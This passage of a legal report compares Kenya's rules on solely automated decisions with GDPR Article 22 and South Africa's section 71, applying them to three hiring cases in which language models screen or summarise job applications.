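Section 35 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (Kenya Law, 2019) gives every data subject a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that produces legal effects or "significantly affects" them. It does not require the processing to provide a profile, so it can cover the burst-pipe cancellations. It also omits the word "similarly", which Article 22 puts before "significantly affects", so a Kenyan court could accept a somewhat smaller effect.

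The exceptions are close to the European ones. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the data subject, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on consent. The act defines consent as "express", so this exception is about as strict as the GDPR's. Consent is unlikely to help the employer in case A, because under the regulations that accompany the act, it is not free if it is a non-negotiable part of the terms or if refusing it would harm the person.

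Kenyan law gives people stronger protection after a decision. A controller must notify the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it has taken a solely automated decision. The exceptions remove only the right in subsection (1), so this duty applies even to lawful automated decisions. Each applicant whom the model rejects in case A should therefore receive a letter or email saying that the decision was automated. Neither Article 22 nor section 71 requires this notice.

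The applicant may then ask the employer to reconsider the decision or to take a new one that is not based solely on automated processing. The employer must consider any relevant information she provides, comply with the request, and tell her in writing what it did and the outcome. An employer that only reruns the model might argue that it has reconsidered the decision. She can prevent this by asking for a new decision, which must involve a person.

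The time limits are vague. The wording literally allows her to make her request only "after a reasonable period" from the notice, though the drafters presumably meant within one. CIPIT's *A Comparative Perspective On Privacy Safeguards in Kenya and Uganda* contrasts this wording with Uganda's fixed limit of 21 days. The employer also has a "reasonable period" to respond, and a job can easily go to someone else in that time.

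Kenya's duty to notify and reconsider also binds a data processor that takes such a decision. In Europe the controller is responsible for these safeguards, so a screening company that only follows an employer's instructions can refer the applicant to the employer. A Kenyan applicant could argue that a screening company has itself taken the decision if its software rejects people and emails them. The argument is weaker against the provider of the underlying model, which only returns text to the screening company.

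### "Without any human involvement"

*The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (Kenya Law, 2022) add duties to section 35. Under regulation 22, an organisation must provide meaningful information about the logic involved, explain the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing, and ensure people can obtain human intervention and express their point of view. It must also "ensure the prevention of errors" and process data in a way that eliminates discriminatory effects and bias.

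The GDPR puts its similar requirements about errors and discrimination in the preamble, as a matter of minimising risk. The Kenyan wording is binding, and no language model can satisfy a literal reading of it. An employer can hardly claim to have prevented errors if its model rejects an application on one run and accepts it on the next.

Kenya's regulation 22 defines an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement". A recruiter who clicks "reject" without reading anything is involved in some sense, so on a literal reading the duty to explain the logic does not apply. However, the definition applies only within the regulation, and section 35 of the act keeps the word "solely". If a court held that a decision is still solely automated when the recruiter clicks without reading, the applicant would have a right to notice and a new decision under the act, but she might still lack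 the regulation's right to the logic. A court could also refuse to read the regulation more narrowly than section 35, under which it was made.

Kenya's supervisory authority, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, takes the wider view of what counts as an automated decision. Its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) defines automated decisions as those made without "any meaningful human involvement". The Office also expects organisations to set standards for their reviewers' authority, competence and information. This would bring most decisions that reviewers approve without real consideration under section 35, though the note is guidance and cannot amend the regulation.

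### Kenyan guidance on AI advice and generative models

The note goes further than the act on AI used in an advisory role. It requires organisations that use AI in employment screening to tell candidates about the tools, have a person review "AI-recommended hiring or termination decisions" and let candidates contest those decisions. Its compliance checklist calls for a human review mechanism wherever an AI system makes or "significantly contribute[s]" to decisions about people, and for an explanation of the decision logic on request.

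If this were binding, the applicant in case B could ask for a review and an explanation even though a recruiter made the decision. An employer would object that section 35 covers only solely automated decisions and that the Office cannot extend it through a checklist that states it is not legal advice. The Office could answer that fairness and transparency are separate principles of the act. Following the note is the easier course for an employer, who mostly has to tell candidates about the tool and have somebody ready to review the decision.

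The Office treats generative AI separately. Its definition of a large language model includes summarising, classifying and translating text, which covers cases A to C. The Office says organisations should take measures against invented or inaccurate statements about people, particularly where someone may rely on them for a decision. They should also set up ways for people to have such statements corrected or deleted, and tell people, where appropriate, about AI-generated content that may materially affect their rights. Being told would help the applicant in case C, who otherwise has no reason to suspect that a recruiter read a summary instead of her letter. The Office does not explain in this part of the note when a language model's output is itself a decision under section 35.

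Some of the note's tests suit a scorecard better than a chatbot. Before using a system, an organisation should verify that the system can generate intelligible explanations of its main outputs. Any current language model passes this test because it can write intelligible reasons for any output, but experiments on such explanations found that they can mislead. The organisation should also test the human review mechanism in advance, which partly meets Green's demand for proof that oversight works. But this test checks whether people can effectively request and receive a review, and a review that is easy to obtain can still miss the model's mistakes.

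The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (2026) published a second note, on emerging technologies, in July. It also has a section on automated decisions.

### Complaints, courts and bills in Kenya

By January 2026 the Office had received 9,061 complaints and issued 357 determinations, 184 compensation orders and 20 penalty notices, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). These totals do not show how many cases concerned automated decisions. The searches for this report did not cover individual determinations, including those on digital lenders, or Kenyan court rulings, so it is unclear whether anyone has applied section 35.

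A first case would most likely concern lending. According to a University of Nairobi commentary (2026), the Central Bank's 2022 rules on digital credit acknowledge algorithmic lending but do not regulate how the algorithms decide. Borrowers therefore depend on section 35 for much of their protection. The Office's guidance gives the example of a fictional digital lender that must disclose its AI scoring, offer human review and be able to explain the main factors behind a bad score.

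Kenya's High Court has already enforced the impact assessment requirement against a technology company. *Revisiting the Data Protection Act, 2019* (Gichana, 2025) describes the Worldcoin case, in which the court prohibited the company from collecting biometric data with its scanning device because its impact assessment was missing or inadequate, and ordered it to destroy the data it had. The case did not concern automated decisions, but the regulations also require an impact assessment for automated decisions with significant effects, and the act requires organisations to submit the report 60 days before processing starts. An office that decides on the spot to rank applicants with its translation tool cannot meet that deadline.

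Gichana also reports that a draft 2025 amendment bill would list protection from automated decisions among the act's explicit data subject rights, and argues that the right is not formally enforceable at present. That seems too pessimistic, since it is already called a right in section 35 and the Office can investigate infringements of any right under the act. Still, if the bill adds the right to the list in section 26, applicants would be told about it before they apply, because section 29 requires organisations to inform people of the rights on that list before collecting their data.

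The draft would also allow anyone to lodge a complaint. Gichana worries about frivolous complaints, but the change would let an organisation that discovers a hidden automated screening system complain without first finding a rejected applicant. A web search found no later news of the draft, and Kenya Law's text of the act, last revised in December 2022, does not contain the change.

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026 is a separate proposal that would define AI broadly, including automated decision-making and language processing, and create an AI commissioner, according to a digest from the Parliament of Kenya (2026). EY (2026), which still described it as a bill in June, reports that section 28 would require providers and deployers to disclose how far a system is automated and what part people play. For automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the section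 would refer back to the safeguards in the Data Protection Act, so the uncertainty about "solely" would apply here too. The Standard's *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* reports that people could seek human intervention and challenge decisions involving high-risk systems. Those rights would cover case B unless Parliament limits them to solely automated decisions.

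### The three laws compared

The results for cases A to C in the table are arguments based on the laws' wording and on European cases, because no known ruling under any of the three laws concerns a language model.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | South Africa, section 71 | Kenya, section 35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Solely automated decision with legal consequences or a substantial effect, from processing intended to provide a profile; protects companies too | Solely automated decision with legal or significant effects |
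| Human role that avoids the rule | Meaningful involvement, and the person must not draw strongly on the output | Not defined | Meaningful involvement, according to the regulator; any involvement, under regulation 22 |
| Exceptions | Necessary for a contract; authorised by law; explicit consent | Connected with a contract, if the request was met or safeguards exist; law or code of conduct | Necessary for a contract; authorised by law; express consent |
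| Notice | When collecting the data, and on request | None in section 71 | In writing after each decision |
| Explanation | Procedure and principles actually applied | Enough about the underlying logic to make representations | Meaningful information about the logic, under regulation 22 |
| Review | Human intervention, own point of view, contest | Representations, with no express right to a human reader | Reconsideration, or a new decision not based solely on automation |
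| Case A, automatic rejection | Probably unlawful with 400 applications | Lawful with safeguards if the output is a profile; outside the section if not | Probably unlawful with 400 applications; if an exception applies, the applicant can still demand a human decision |
| Case B, score for a recruiter | Covered if she draws strongly on the score or does not really review | Probably a profile, but covered only if a court discounts her role | Covered if her review is empty; the guidance expects human review in any event |
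| Case C, summary for a recruiter | Probably outside | Probably outside, although the summary may be a profile | Probably outside; the guidance on generative AI applies |
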